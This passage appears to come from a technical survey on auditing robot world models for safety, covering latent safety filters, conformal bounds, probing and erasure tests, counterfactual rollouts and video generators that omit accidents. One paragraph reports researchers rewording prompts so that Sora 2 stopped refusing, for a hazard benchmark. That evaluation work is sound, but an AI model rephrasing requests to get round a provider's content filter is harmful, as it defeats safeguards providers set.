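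1. If $\Phi(x) = \Phi(x')$, then $r(\Phi(x), a) = r(\Phi(x'), a)$, because the filter receives the same input both times.
2. If $a$ is safe in $x$ and harmful in $x'$, that one decision is wrong in one of them.

Watching for prediction errors while the robot runs doesn't always reveal a missing safety variable. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious when observed latent states differ from predicted ones. This can compensate for errors in predicting what the latent state contains, but a model can predict its latent states perfectly while something they don't represent goes wrong.

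*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a pole balanced on a cart, on a track that extends 2 metres either side of the centre. The encoder records the pole's angle and speed but nothing about the cart. In one run the cart starts at rest in the centre, and in another 1.5 metres off centre and moving. The pole behaves identically in both, so the latent states, control signals and prediction errors are the same throughout. The carts leave the track at opposite ends, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8 seconds.

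Dropping a variable does less damage if its deviations die out by themselves, because the filter can then add a safety margin that covers the least safe state on the fibre. *Latent Safety Filters* calls the required margin the fibre defect, which is the most that true safety can fall below its value at a chosen reference state on the same fibre. No finite margin is enough if the deviations grow without limit and safety keeps falling with them.

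The same paper estimates this margin for small learned encoders of the cart and pole. Adding a training loss for reading out the cart's position cut the median estimate from 0.803 to 0.032, or from 1.6 metres of track to 6 centimetres. The latent model's error was slightly higher on average with the added loss, so it would not have shown which encoders had kept the position. These encoders received the true physical state as input, which is much easier than working from images.

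### Counting the cost with cells

With camera images, two logged moments almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so an auditor can't count fibres directly. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian instead group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard, where a transition is one logged action together with its outcome. Suppose a log contains 100 safe transitions and 10 hazards in four cells:

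| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards, so the overlap is $(30+15+5)/100 = 0.5$. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazards must refuse all three cells, which hold half of the safe transitions. If it may accept one hazard in ten, it can accept cell B and refuse only 20 safe transitions. If the encoder placed B's single hazard in cell D, the overlap would fall to 0.2.

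Overlap depends on cell size. A single cell containing every transition gives an overlap of 1, and a separate cell for each transition gives 0. Overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the same data with equally fine cells, but an overlap of 0.5 means little by itself.

### Three places for safety labels

Safety labels can train the world model itself, a separate encoder beside it, or a small network on top of the finished model. The small network is enough if the variable is in the latent state but hard to read. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), for example, a user shows the robot a picture of a situation to avoid, and a filter measures how similar the present situation is. In a simulated driving task, the filter's balanced accuracy was 0.755 when it compared the raw latent states. A small network trained on top to reflect the car's true position raised this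 to 0.942, so the frozen model must have contained that position.

Mootz and colleagues tested a case where the variable was missing. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random place. The block appears in the camera images but not in the separate readings of the ball's position and speed. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The world model learned to predict its next latent state and to recover the ball's actions. Toso and colleagues' theory suggests that this training favours what the actions can move, which does not include the block.

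A set of 600 scene pairs isolates the effect of the block's position. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball position, speed, goal and action. Only the block's position differs, and it makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates the pair if it refuses the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one. All the filters were calibrated to accept about 2% of hazards.

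| | Planner's latent state | Trained jointly on safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

The filter on the planner's latent state rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. Moving the block changed this latent state by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between the latent states of unrelated scenes. The separate encoder serves as a recovery reference. It found the block in the same images, so the loss occurs in the world model's encoder.

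Joint training helped surprisingly little, given how well reward labels had preserved Pendharkar's patch. In the maze, training had to balance the safety loss against the prediction losses, and Mootz and colleagues tried only one weighting. A heavier weight on the safety loss might have preserved more of the block.

### How hazards slip under the bound

All three filters kept to roughly the intended 2%, yet the one on the planner's latent state let through 15% of the hazards that the block caused. Both can be true because conformal calibration bounds an average over all hazards. Suppose a tenth of the hazards involve the block and the rest involve only walls. A filter that accepts 15.3% of the block hazards and 0.3% of the wall hazards accepts

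$$0.1 \times 15.3\% + 0.9 \times 0.3\% = 1.8\%$$

of hazards overall. It does very well on walls, whose positions never change, and this makes up for a block that it can't detect. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general warning that an average guarantee does not prevent systematic failure in one part of the population. For a delivery robot, that part might be the people in the corridor, if most of the recorded hazards were walls and furniture.

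*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) describes a possible remedy, which is to calibrate separately for each group. The filter could compute one threshold from wall hazards and another from block hazards, and apply the stricter one. At the 2% level, each type would need at least 49 recorded examples, which may be hard to collect for injuries. An auditor would also have to identify the groups in advance.

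Separate thresholds don't restore information about the block that is missing from the latent state. If a filter can't distinguish a blocked path from a clear one, it can reject more block hazards only by also rejecting the same actions when the path is clear. Tightening the overall limit also makes the filter reject more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the limit from 2% to 0.2%, the filter on the planner's latent state rejected 67% of safe actions, compared with 28% for the separate encoder.

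These differences affected what the robot could do. When the goal was reachable, the planner reached it in 72% of episodes without a filter, 39% with the filter on its own latent state, 32% with joint training and 72% with the separate encoder. The separate encoder also reduced the share of all episodes ending in contact with the block from 11% to 1%. Wall contacts fell from 37% to 6%, although the more cautious filters almost eliminated them.

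The comparison covers one maze and one world model, and the first two designs had a single training run each. The designs also differ in architecture as well as in where the labels were used. The separate encoder is a convolutional network and the other two designs use a vision transformer, so some of the separate encoder's advantage may come from being better at finding small objects. Refusal rates also depend on the classifier. The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions when given the true positions of the ball and the block, more than with the separate encoder. The 2% bound applies to the random actions in the recordings. A planner that searches for fast routes may propose a different mix of actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to planned actions for future work.

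## Testing whether the model's forecasts depend on an encoded variable

A probe can find a variable in the latent state even if the predictor doesn't use it. To test whether the predictor uses it, an auditor can compare how much the forecasts change with the variable to how much the real outcomes do. The auditor can also alter the variable in the latent state and check whether the forecast changes to match.

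Overall forecast accuracy can't replace these tests. For example, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a measure of rollout accuracy that weights each latent number by how much it varies. A foot that affects a few numbers in a few frames would hardly change the score.

### PokeWorld and its recovery references

Tan and colleagues designed PokeWorld, the simulated world of identical-looking objects described earlier, for the first kind of test. The simulator draws each object's mass, drag and stiffness at random, and each affects the motion differently. Drag slows a gliding object, whatever its mass. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's speed. Stiffness determines how high and brief the peak force is when the finger hits the object, but hardly affects where the object goes afterwards.

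Tan and colleagues obtained their recovery references from a recurrent network that read 16 steps of sensor data. The network recovered stiffness with a score of 0.78, while a linear regression on the same data scored only 0.20. A reference also depends on the situation. For drag, it was 0.41 on recordings with contact, where objects rarely glide, and 0.99 on free glides.

With these references in hand, they compared world models that differed only in how training used the sensors:

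| Use of touch in training | Probe's score for stiffness |
|---|---|
| None | −0.03 |
| Input only | −0.01 |
| Prediction target only | 0.43 |
| Input and prediction target | 0.50 |
| *Recovery reference* | *0.78* |

The models in the second and fourth rows used the finger's own motion in the same way as touch. Nonlinear probes gave almost the same scores. Under a squared-error loss, the best forecast is the average outcome given the latent state, so keeping a variable lowers the loss only if the variable shifts that average. Stiffness shifts future touch readings but hardly affects future images. When Tan and colleagues left the moments of contact out of the touch loss, the score for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.00.

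### The slope ratio

To measure forecast dependence, Tan and colleagues fit two regressions across many episodes. One estimates how much the forecast $\hat y$ changes with a property $\theta$, and the other how much the true outcome $y$ changes with it. Both hold the starting situation and the other two properties fixed. The slope ratio is:

$$S = \frac{\beta_{\hat y \mid \theta}}{\beta_{y \mid \theta}}$$

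It is 1 if the forecasts depend on the property as the physics does, and 0 if they don't depend on it at all.

Suppose an object is gliding at 1 unit per second. With drag $\gamma$, its speed after $t$ seconds is $e^{-\gamma t}$, so in 0.8 seconds it travels $(1-e^{-0.8\gamma})/\gamma$ units. That is 0.55 if $\gamma$ is 1 and 0.30 if $\gamma$ is 3, a drop of 0.25. Three models might forecast:

| Forecast for $\gamma = 1$ | Forecast for $\gamma = 3$ | Change | $S$ |
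|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.2 |

The first model underestimates every glide but has a slope ratio of 1, because $S$ measures the response to drag and not overall accuracy. Similarly, the PokeWorld model that both received and predicted touch made glide forecasts that were too short on the whole but had a slope ratio for drag of 1.04, even though a linear probe read drag poorly (0.12 on recordings with contact).

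The third row resembles the PokeWorld model that forecast longer distances as drag increased, even though a probe could read drag from it almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues had given that model the object's position and speed as extra inputs, along with extra training targets that directly revealed each property. An auditor who saw only the probe's score would have preferred this model.

A slope ratio below 1 is not always a fault in the model. If the sensors reveal a property only partly, the best forecast relies on an estimate $\hat\theta$ that stays closer to the average than the truth does. For the best possible estimate under squared error, the slope of $\hat\theta$ on $\theta$ is

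$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta,\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)} = R^2$$

where $R^2$ is the score of that estimate. If the outcome changes in proportion to the property, the slope ratio of an ideal forecaster therefore equals the best achievable recovery score. Where drag can be recovered with a score of only 0.41, a slope ratio of about 0.4 is as much as an auditor should expect.

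The auditor also has to choose an outcome that the variable affects. The foot in the corridor doesn't slow the robot, so the true slope for the robot's arrival time is zero and $S$ is undefined. The force on the foot would be a suitable outcome, if the auditor can read it from the rollout. PokeWorld assigns properties at random, but in the corridor logs the presence of people is correlated with braking. A fair comparison therefore needs a simulator, or staged trials in which the robot carries out the same actions with and without a dummy foot.

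### Whether the variable changes the effect of an action

A planner compares actions, so it is important to test whether the variable changes the difference between their predicted outcomes. To do this, Tan and colleagues started from one situation, applied two action sequences, such as a push and a retreat, and calculated the slope ratio for the difference in outcomes.

Their simplest models could not pass this test because they forecast several steps ahead by adding a term computed from the history to one computed from the actions. Subtracting the forecast for a retreat from the forecast for a push cancels the history term, so the predicted effect of a push is the same for every object. The slope ratio for stiffness was 0.53 for such a model's forecasts of peak force with recorded actions, but 0.00 for the predicted difference between a push and a retreat. In a corridor, a model built this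 way would predict the same benefit from braking whether or not someone stood ahead.

Tan and colleagues then trained models whose forecasts could combine history and actions freely. In each cell below, the first number is the probe's score at the start of the test and the second is the slope ratio. For mass and stiffness, the ratio concerns the effect of an action, and for drag it concerns the distance travelled after the finger lets go.

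| Property | Baseline | Extra training targets | True values as inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.23 | 0.84 / 0.56 |
| Stiffness | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.89 |
| Drag | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.41 / 0.12 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

The extra targets made mass almost five times as readable, but the error in the predicted effect of a push did not fall. Even when a model received the true mass, its predictions changed with mass at little more than half the correct rate, so missing information can't fully explain the error.

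Part of the problem was how the forecasting component was trained. Tan and colleagues took the model with extra targets, froze its predictor, and trained new output networks on thousands of simulated pushes. A network trained to match future latent states had a relative error of 0.34 and a slope ratio for mass of 0.18. One trained on the difference the push made had an error of 0.19 and a ratio of 0.60. Repeating this second kind of training on the baseline's predictor also gave an error of 0.19, but a slope ratio of only 0.06. Two networks can therefore predict the effects of pushes equally well on average even when one's predictions depend on mass ten times as strongly as the other's.

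### Force on a real robot

Tan and colleagues also trained models on RH20T, a collection of robot recordings with camera images, arm positions and forces, and tested them on 12 tasks not in the training data. The recordings have no labels for hidden properties such as mass, so the researchers could test whether force was readable from the latent states, but not whether forecasts depended on force as they should.

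A probe for the current force scored 0.91 on an untrained network that received force as an input. After training with only image-based targets, the score was −0.16, so training had made force unreadable to the probe. When the model also had to predict force and arm position, the score was 0.88. For force 0.4 seconds ahead, this model scored 0.47, about the same as a recurrent network trained on the raw sensor history (0.46). A model that had to predict force but received only images scored below zero on both tests. On these recordings, the model therefore needed force as an input as well as a target, whereas in PokeWorld predicting touch had been enough without receiving it.

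### Erasing a variable

In the second kind of test, the auditor edits the latent state, runs the predictor from the edited state, and compares the new forecast with the original. This test doesn't require matching outcomes from the real world.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses a variable by erasing it from the model's representation. They train a linear probe to predict the variable, remove the direction the probe uses, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe beats always guessing the most common label. They applied this to BERT, which predicts words in a sentence. Erasing detailed parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions, as a control, cut it to 56%, so part of the damage came from removing so much of the representation. A probe could also easily identify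 the start of a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for guessing, but erasing this information left BERT's accuracy at 94%, so BERT apparently did not use it from the layer where it was erased onwards.

A further control gives the erased label back and retrains the later layers. For parts of speech this restored the accuracy to 93%, but for grammatical relations only to 74%, which suggests that the erasure had removed other useful information too. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that does less damage. It rests on a proof that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the average latent state is the same for every label. For a latent state $x$, the smallest edit that achieves this is

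$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,\big(x - \mathbb{E}[x]\big)$$

$W$ rescales the latent states so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ selects the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Erasing parts of speech from BERT this way required removing 17 directions, compared with 360 for the repeated-probe method. The edit had its largest effect in layer 11, whereas the repeated-probe method had its largest effect in layer 6, perhaps because it also removed unrelated information.

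LEACE also works for continuous variables such as position, but it removes only linear information. Suppose one latent number rises by 1 when a person is ahead in a narrow corridor and falls by 1 when a person is ahead in a wide one. If both kinds of corridor are equally common, the number's average is the same with and without people, so LEACE does not change it. A predictor that also has the corridor's width can still use the number to work out that someone is there. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE's guarantee holds over the whole dataset and not within each subgroup. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) warns that successful linear erasure does not prove that a model no longer relies on a concept. If a forecast stays the same after an erasure, the predictor may be using information that the erasure missed.

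A model can use information that a linear probe can't find if the rest of the model is nonlinear, as a world model's predictor usually is. Elazar and colleagues reason that a model can't use information a probe can't find, so they apply erasure only where a probe succeeds. The glide forecasts in PokeWorld are a reason to test whether the model uses a variable even when a probe for it scores poorly.

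Erasure tests on world models are still rare. *AVL-JEPA* describes one that deletes the main directions in which the predicted results of different actions vary, then measures how well the model can still identify the action with the largest physical effect. Those directions are not tied to a named variable, so an auditor can't learn anything from the test about people specifically.

### Inserting a variable

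The auditor can also change a variable's value instead of removing it, for example by editing the latent state to encode "person ahead" when the corridor is empty. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) says such an edit should be complete, meaning that the latent state fully represents the new value, and selective, meaning that other variables stay unchanged. (This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.) Separate probes, trained on other data, are used to check both properties. In the corridor example, their outputs after the edit should indicate a person ahead, with robot speed and corridor width unchanged.

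Canby and colleagues tested methods for editing BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In the final layer, the best insertion method scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, where 1 is perfect. The erasure method it builds on, which uses the same probes, scored 0.33 and 0.78. They suggest that erasure does badly because every English sentence has a singular or plural subject, so no real input would produce the erased state. In earlier layers, nonlinear edits were the most reliable.

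For much the same reason, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, restricts LEACE to concepts that can be absent, such as a symptom. "Person ahead" can be absent, so an auditor can erase it and check the edited state against real empty corridors. Every object has mass, so the auditor has to replace one mass with another.

A simple way to insert a value is to copy it from another recording. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested a network that predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum. A linear probe read the pendulum's energy from the network's hidden state with a perfect score. They took the direction $\hat u$ that the probe used and overwrote the hidden state $h(s)$ along it with the value from a donor state $s'$:

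$$h' = h(s) + \hat u\,\big(\hat u^\top h(s') - \hat u^\top h(s)\big)$$

The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the forecast was −0.01. When a new output was trained on the same hidden states to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy, the correlation rose to 0.97. The information about energy was therefore usable, although predicting the next moment did not require it.

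Correlation can miss some of the ways a model uses a variable. If more energy moved the forecast to the right for a pendulum swinging right, and to the left for one swinging left, the two effects would cancel. Liao and Cao also point out that a model may store a variable in several directions at once, so overwriting only one of them understates how much the model uses the variable. Even so, among models whose probes all scored a perfect 1.00, the measure predicted which ones would stay accurate in unfamiliar conditions, with a correlation of 0.97.

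### One edit, twelve steps

Changing the next prediction is easier than producing a whole rollout that fits the edit. Zhang's shifts along probe directions, for instance, changed a model's next-token probabilities, but Zhang did not check whether they led to the intended future. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen set this harder test for a model that summarises two colliding discs in 192 numbers. They wanted to change one disc's velocity by editing the latent state once, as follows:

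1. For 1,024 situations, they recorded the latent state with the disc's real velocity and with a changed velocity, and took the difference.
2. They found the few directions that best captured these differences.
3. They fitted a linear formula that takes the discs' present state and the desired change in velocity, and gives the distance to move along each direction.
4. In new situations, they applied the formula once and let the model run for 12 steps without further observations or corrections.

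Liu and Chen compared the rollouts with a simulation of the changed velocity. Edits along one or two directions failed, and four was the smallest number that worked. They then kept the procedure unchanged and repeated it on three newly trained models. To pass, a model had to produce an acceptable rollout in at least 80% of cases, both when the discs didn't collide and when they did. The procedure counted as replicated if two of the three models passed.

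| New model | Without a collision | With a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | Pass |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | Pass |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | Fail |

Random edits of the same size didn't reach the target in any of the three models, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or made at the wrong time also failed. The two-of-three rule is lenient, though, because a procedure that works on half of all trained models would satisfy it half the time. Each model also needed its own four directions, so an auditor has to run the test on the exact model that will control the robot.

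The four directions can be used to edit the latent state, but they are not where the model stores velocity. In a linear approximation of the model's dynamics, about 98% of the edit's influence had spread to other directions after one step. An alarm that monitored only those four directions would probably miss most of the edit's later effects.

Liu and Chen's test of position edits was inconclusive. They moved a disc slightly and made the corresponding edit to the latent state. The rollouts passed the accuracy test in all three development models, but so did rollouts after a random edit and after no edit. Perhaps the shifts were too small for the test to detect. If an auditor moves a foot by 10 centimetres and accepts errors of 15, a model that never represented the foot will pass. The models may still encode position, but the result shows that an auditor needs the random-edit and no-edit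 controls, especially in the corridor, where the foot's position is what matters.

The model also had an easier task than a robot's world model would have. It received the discs' positions and velocities as numbers instead of images, its training included examples of changed velocities, and it took no actions during the rollouts.

### Combining the probe with the test of use

Readability and use are both matters of degree, and the recovery reference is the natural standard for each. In rough terms, an auditor can place "person ahead" in one of four cells:

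| | Forecasts depend on the person | Forecasts don't depend on the person |
|---|---|---|
| **A probe finds the person** | The planner can take the person into account if its score counts harm to them. The auditor still has to check the direction and size of the effect, because a model may forecast that people step aside when they don't. Stiffness in PokeWorld's baseline model belongs here. | The planner will choose the same route with or without the person. An alarm based on the probe could still stop the robot, but avoiding people by planning requires retraining the predictor. The pendulum's energy belongs here. |
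| **A probe doesn't find the person** | The predictor may use a form of the information that the probe misses, or a clue that usually accompanies people. The auditor should try nonlinear probes and decoys, and can't yet rely on an alarm that reads the latent state. Drag in PokeWorld's glide forecasts comes close to this case. | The planner has nothing to work with. The recovery reference shows whether to change the sensors or the encoder, and until then the robot needs a separate safety system. Mass in PokeWorld's baseline model belongs here. |

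## Simulating harmful and irreversible actions inside the model

A model's forecasts may depend on whether a person is present and still greatly understate how severe a collision would be. To check how much harm the model predicts, an auditor can run it twice, changing only one thing, such as the robot's action or the presence of a person, and compare the rollouts. This counterfactual comparison tests the model's forecasts, whereas the maze scenes that differed only in the position of a block tested a filter's decisions.

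### Change one thing and keep the luck the same

In the corridor, the test has four steps:

1. Encode one recorded moment in which a person is leaning against the wall with a foot out.
2. Roll the model forward twice, once driving straight on and once swinging wide. Alternatively, keep the actions the same and remove the person from the starting image.
3. If the model uses random draws, use the same draws in both rollouts.
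4. Read the predicted harm from each rollout, such as the force on the foot, and compare the difference with the one in a reference, such as a simulator.

Without step 3, the difference between the rollouts mixes the effect of the action with luck, such as whether the person happens to shift their weight. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, work out how much this matters. If an auditor averages the difference over $M$ pairs of rollouts, the variance of the result is

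$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{M}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of the outcome under the two actions and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes. With independent draws, $\rho$ is zero. If shared draws raise it to 0.9 and the spreads are equal, 10 pairs are as informative as 100 independent ones.

Running more pairs can't correct every error that independent draws cause. Suppose the person stumbles into the robot's way in 20% of cases, and both routes hit them when they do. Switching routes then never causes a collision, but with independent draws, the new route hits the person and the old one misses in $0.2 \times 0.8 = 16\%$ of pairs. Independent draws can also underestimate how often switching causes a collision. If the person steps left or right with equal probability, and one route hits them only on the left and the other only on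 the right, switching causes a collision in 50% of situations, but independent draws give 25%. The average effect of switching is correct in both examples, so an auditor who needs only the average can use independent draws with more rollouts.

Using the same random seed is enough only if each random draw represents the same event in both rollouts. Yang and colleagues prove that we can't determine this from ordinary logs, for the same reason that we couldn't tell from survival rates how many of the patients killed by the allergy would otherwise have lived.

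A simulator can show what a different action would have caused, because an auditor can copy its exact state and run a second action with the same seed. Yang and colleagues propose to test their model this way but report no results. Staged trials with a dummy foot never repeat a situation exactly, so they give only average effects. Logs are the riskiest reference for checking a model's predictions. If human operators braked whenever they heard footsteps around a corner, and the robot has no microphone, the logs will show people appearing mostly after braking, with no record of the footsteps. A model trained on these logs can wrongly learn that driving on at full speed keeps the corridor empty.

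Yang and colleagues also describe how to use counterfactual rollouts after an accident. The model infers hidden circumstances, such as the friction of the floor, from what happened and reruns the event with other actions. If one of them avoids the harm, the robot's choice of action was at fault, but if none does, a better planner would not have helped at that point.

An auditor can first check whether rollouts with different outcomes are distinguishable. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) rolls a model forward under pairs of action sequences and measures how well the distance between the predicted latent states reveals whether the true outcomes differ. Five common designs scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on two tasks, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Designs with higher scores also planned more successfully (a correlation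 of 0.94 or more, though over only five designs). A safety audit would have to use harm labels as the outcomes, because a model that separates "parcel delivered" from "parcel late" may not separate either from "foot crushed".

### Video generators that leave out the accident

Written records can supply the reference when it's impractical to stage an accident, such as a kitchen fire, for every test. In *ICAT*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted 350 hazards from 88 sources, mostly safety standards and guidance; 42 of the hazards came from accident reports. They turned these into 909 cases involving robots in homes, laboratories and factories. Each case has a picture of the scene before anything goes wrong, an instruction that describes only the robot's actions, and a description of the consequence, which the model doesn't receive. In one example, someone tips frosted shrimp into an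 open pot of oil at about 175 °C, and the frost flashes into steam, which throws hot oil out of the pot.

Lai and colleagues gave the pictures and instructions to six video generators, a kind of system that developers increasingly use to simulate robots. They collected eight videos per case from each generator and counted only the best one. Three annotators, who didn't know which generator had made each video, judged whether it kept the dangerous conditions, whether the robot carried out the risky action, and how well the consequence matched the record in type and severity.

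| Generator | Cases with the right scene and action | Of these, cases with the documented consequence | Full chains, as a share of all 909 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 515 | 121 (23.5%) | 13.3% |
| Sora 2 | 387 | 67 (17.3%) | 7.4% |
| Wan2.5 | 330 | 0 | 0% |
| SkyReels-V2 | 283 | 0 | 0% |
| WoW-1-Wan | 242 | 0 | 0% |
| HunyuanVideo | 229 | 0 | 0% |

The middle column is the most informative for an audit because it excludes cases where the generator failed to draw the scene or the action. Of these videos, 1,385 showed no sign of the documented consequence. Two new annotators watched them and found a different plausible hazard in 117. In the other 1,268, the scene continued as if nothing dangerous had happened.

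Choosing the best of eight videos makes the test easier to pass. If a generator showed an accident in one video out of ten, at least one of eight would contain it 57% of the time. A perfect score isn't the right target, though, because frozen shrimp doesn't cause a fire every time. The records show what can happen but not how often, so the test can reveal that a model misses an accident, but not whether it gives the accident the right probability. The clips are only 5 to 8 seconds long. In 94% of cases the consequence normally starts within three seconds of the risky action, but if the robot acts late in the clip, there may be no time for it to appear.

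Lai and colleagues also asked three certified safety experts to check 300 of the cases against their sources. A majority of the experts approved 84% of these cases on every criterion, and removing the rest changed the percentages in the middle column by at most about one point.

### Refusals, rewritten prompts and matched pairs

A commercial generator may leave out an accident because its provider intervened. Sora 2 refused 42% of requests, and Lai and colleagues reworded the instructions for 214 cases to get videos. When they used only the first eight requests with the original wording and counted refusals as failures, Sora 2's score in the middle column fell from 17.3% to 16.0%. Veo 3.1 rarely refused, but it rewrites every prompt and users can't turn this off, so an auditor can't tell how much of its score is due to the video model and how much to the rewriting.

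Provider filters can't explain all the zeros, because Lai and colleagues ran SkyReels-V2, WoW-1-Wan and HunyuanVideo on their own machines, with no filter or rewriting. These generators can also show accidents. When the instruction named the consequence, they showed it in 84 to 86% of 200 cases, although this test didn't require the rest of the scene to be right. But they apparently don't produce the accident when given only its causes. Their physics may be incomplete, or training may have led them to avoid showing harm unless a prompt asks for it.

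Some safety benchmarks reward the opposite behaviour. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) tests whether video models suppress harmful actions, and criticises one for showing a robot swinging a racket at a person as instructed. This standard is sensible when the videos serve as instructions to a robot, but a planner checking whether a swing would hit someone needs a model that predicts the hit. If developers train a model to meet this standard and then use it as a simulator, it may fail to predict the harm that the planner is checking for.

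A generator could also score well on risky cases by adding fires to everything. Lai and colleagues tested for this with 72 pairs of cases that differ in a single cause, such as whether the food going into the oil is frozen or has been thawed and dried. Among the 68 pairs where Veo 3.1 got both scenes and both actions right, it showed the accident in 16 of the risky versions and 2 of the safe ones. For Sora 2, the counts were 9 and 1 out of 52. Both models respond to the cause, not just to how dangerous the kitchen looks. The other four generators showed no accidents in either version, so the pairs can't show whether they respond to the cause.

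Most planners use latent world models rather than generators like these, and Lai and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over. But the matched pairs would be easy to adapt. An auditor could encode both starting images in a pair, run the same actions from each and apply a harm probe to the rollouts.

### Testing a robot's policy in a video simulator

Google DeepMind uses a video model to look for unsafe behaviour in its robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a version of Veo 2 that the company trained further on robot recordings. The model takes camera images and a sequence of robot poses and generates the video that should follow. The robot's policy takes the generated images and outputs its next movements, which are fed back into the video model. This loop runs for eight seconds.

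The team creates a hazard by adding an object to the first image, so the same policy can run with and without it. They chose situations where the instruction alone doesn't determine whether the robot will act safely. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot moved to the block and touched a human hand next to it. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team then rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

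The evidence is much broader for ordinary performance. Over more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of the policy, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt one policy most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. The team reports no such figure for safety, only examples of unsafe behaviour that it found and confirmed. Measuring how much unsafe behaviour the simulator missed would require staging a random sample of the scenes it rated as safe, as well as the ones it flagged.

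ICAT's results matter less for this use because a person who watches the gripper touch a hand can recognise the danger even if the video shows no injury. The simulator still has to get the robot's path and the contact right. Contact is a weak point, since the team reports difficulty with small objects and shows an example where an object appears from nowhere as the gripper works. Missing consequences would become a serious problem if an automatic score based on visible damage replaced the human judges. The developers also filtered unsafe content from Veo's original training data, which could have removed examples that a safety simulator needs.

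### How a fall disappears from the forecast

A planner that looks at a single rollout per plan can miss an irreversible outcome even when the training data contain plenty of examples. Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate this with their agent on thin ice. The direct route to the goal takes 10 steps, each of five actions, but the agent falls through the ice half the time and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The expected times are

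$$\text{ice: } 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30, \qquad \text{detour: } 20$$

so the detour is better. But a model that minimises squared error predicts the average outcome. If crossing leads to latent state $z_c$ and falling to $z_f$, its forecast is $\tfrac12 z_c + \tfrac12 z_f$, a state that never occurs. (A model trained on absolute error would do no better. It predicts the median, so any fall with a probability below 50% vanishes entirely.)

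Suppose there is a second pond with solid ice, where the first step always leads to exactly this average state. The model makes the same forecast at both ponds, so the planner takes the same route at both. Crossing takes 10 steps at the solid pond and 30 at the thin one, while the detour takes 20 at either. Whichever route the planner chooses, it takes 10 more steps than necessary at one of the ponds. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, which holds however long the planner searches. In their experiments, a planner with single forecasts had an average success rate of 59.6% on four tasks, and giving it at least 20 times as many candidate plans raised that to only 61.8%.

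They also checked the forecasts with a linear probe that detects a fallen agent or object. Just before a real fall, the probe gave the real next frame about a 99% chance of showing a fallen agent or object, but gave the model's single forecast only a 15 to 20% chance. An auditor who reads a harm label from one averaged rollout could therefore conclude that the harm never happens.

Their remedy leaves the world model frozen and adds a small network that turns each forecast into a random sample of possible next states. It learns by minimising the energy score:

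$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde z - z\| \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde z - \tilde z'\|$$

Here $z$ is the state that actually followed, and $\tilde z$ and $\tilde z'$ are two independent samples. Lower scores are better. The first term lowers the score when samples are close to the real outcome, and the second lowers it when they differ from each other. Suppose crossing and falling are a distance $D$ apart. If every sample is midway between the two, the score is $D/2$. If half the samples cross and half fall, the score is $D/2 - D/4 = D/4$, so keeping the outcomes separate is better than averaging them. Chowdhury and colleagues trained this network on 5,000 episodes that the world model had not seen, because the model's errors on its own training data would have made the future look too certain.

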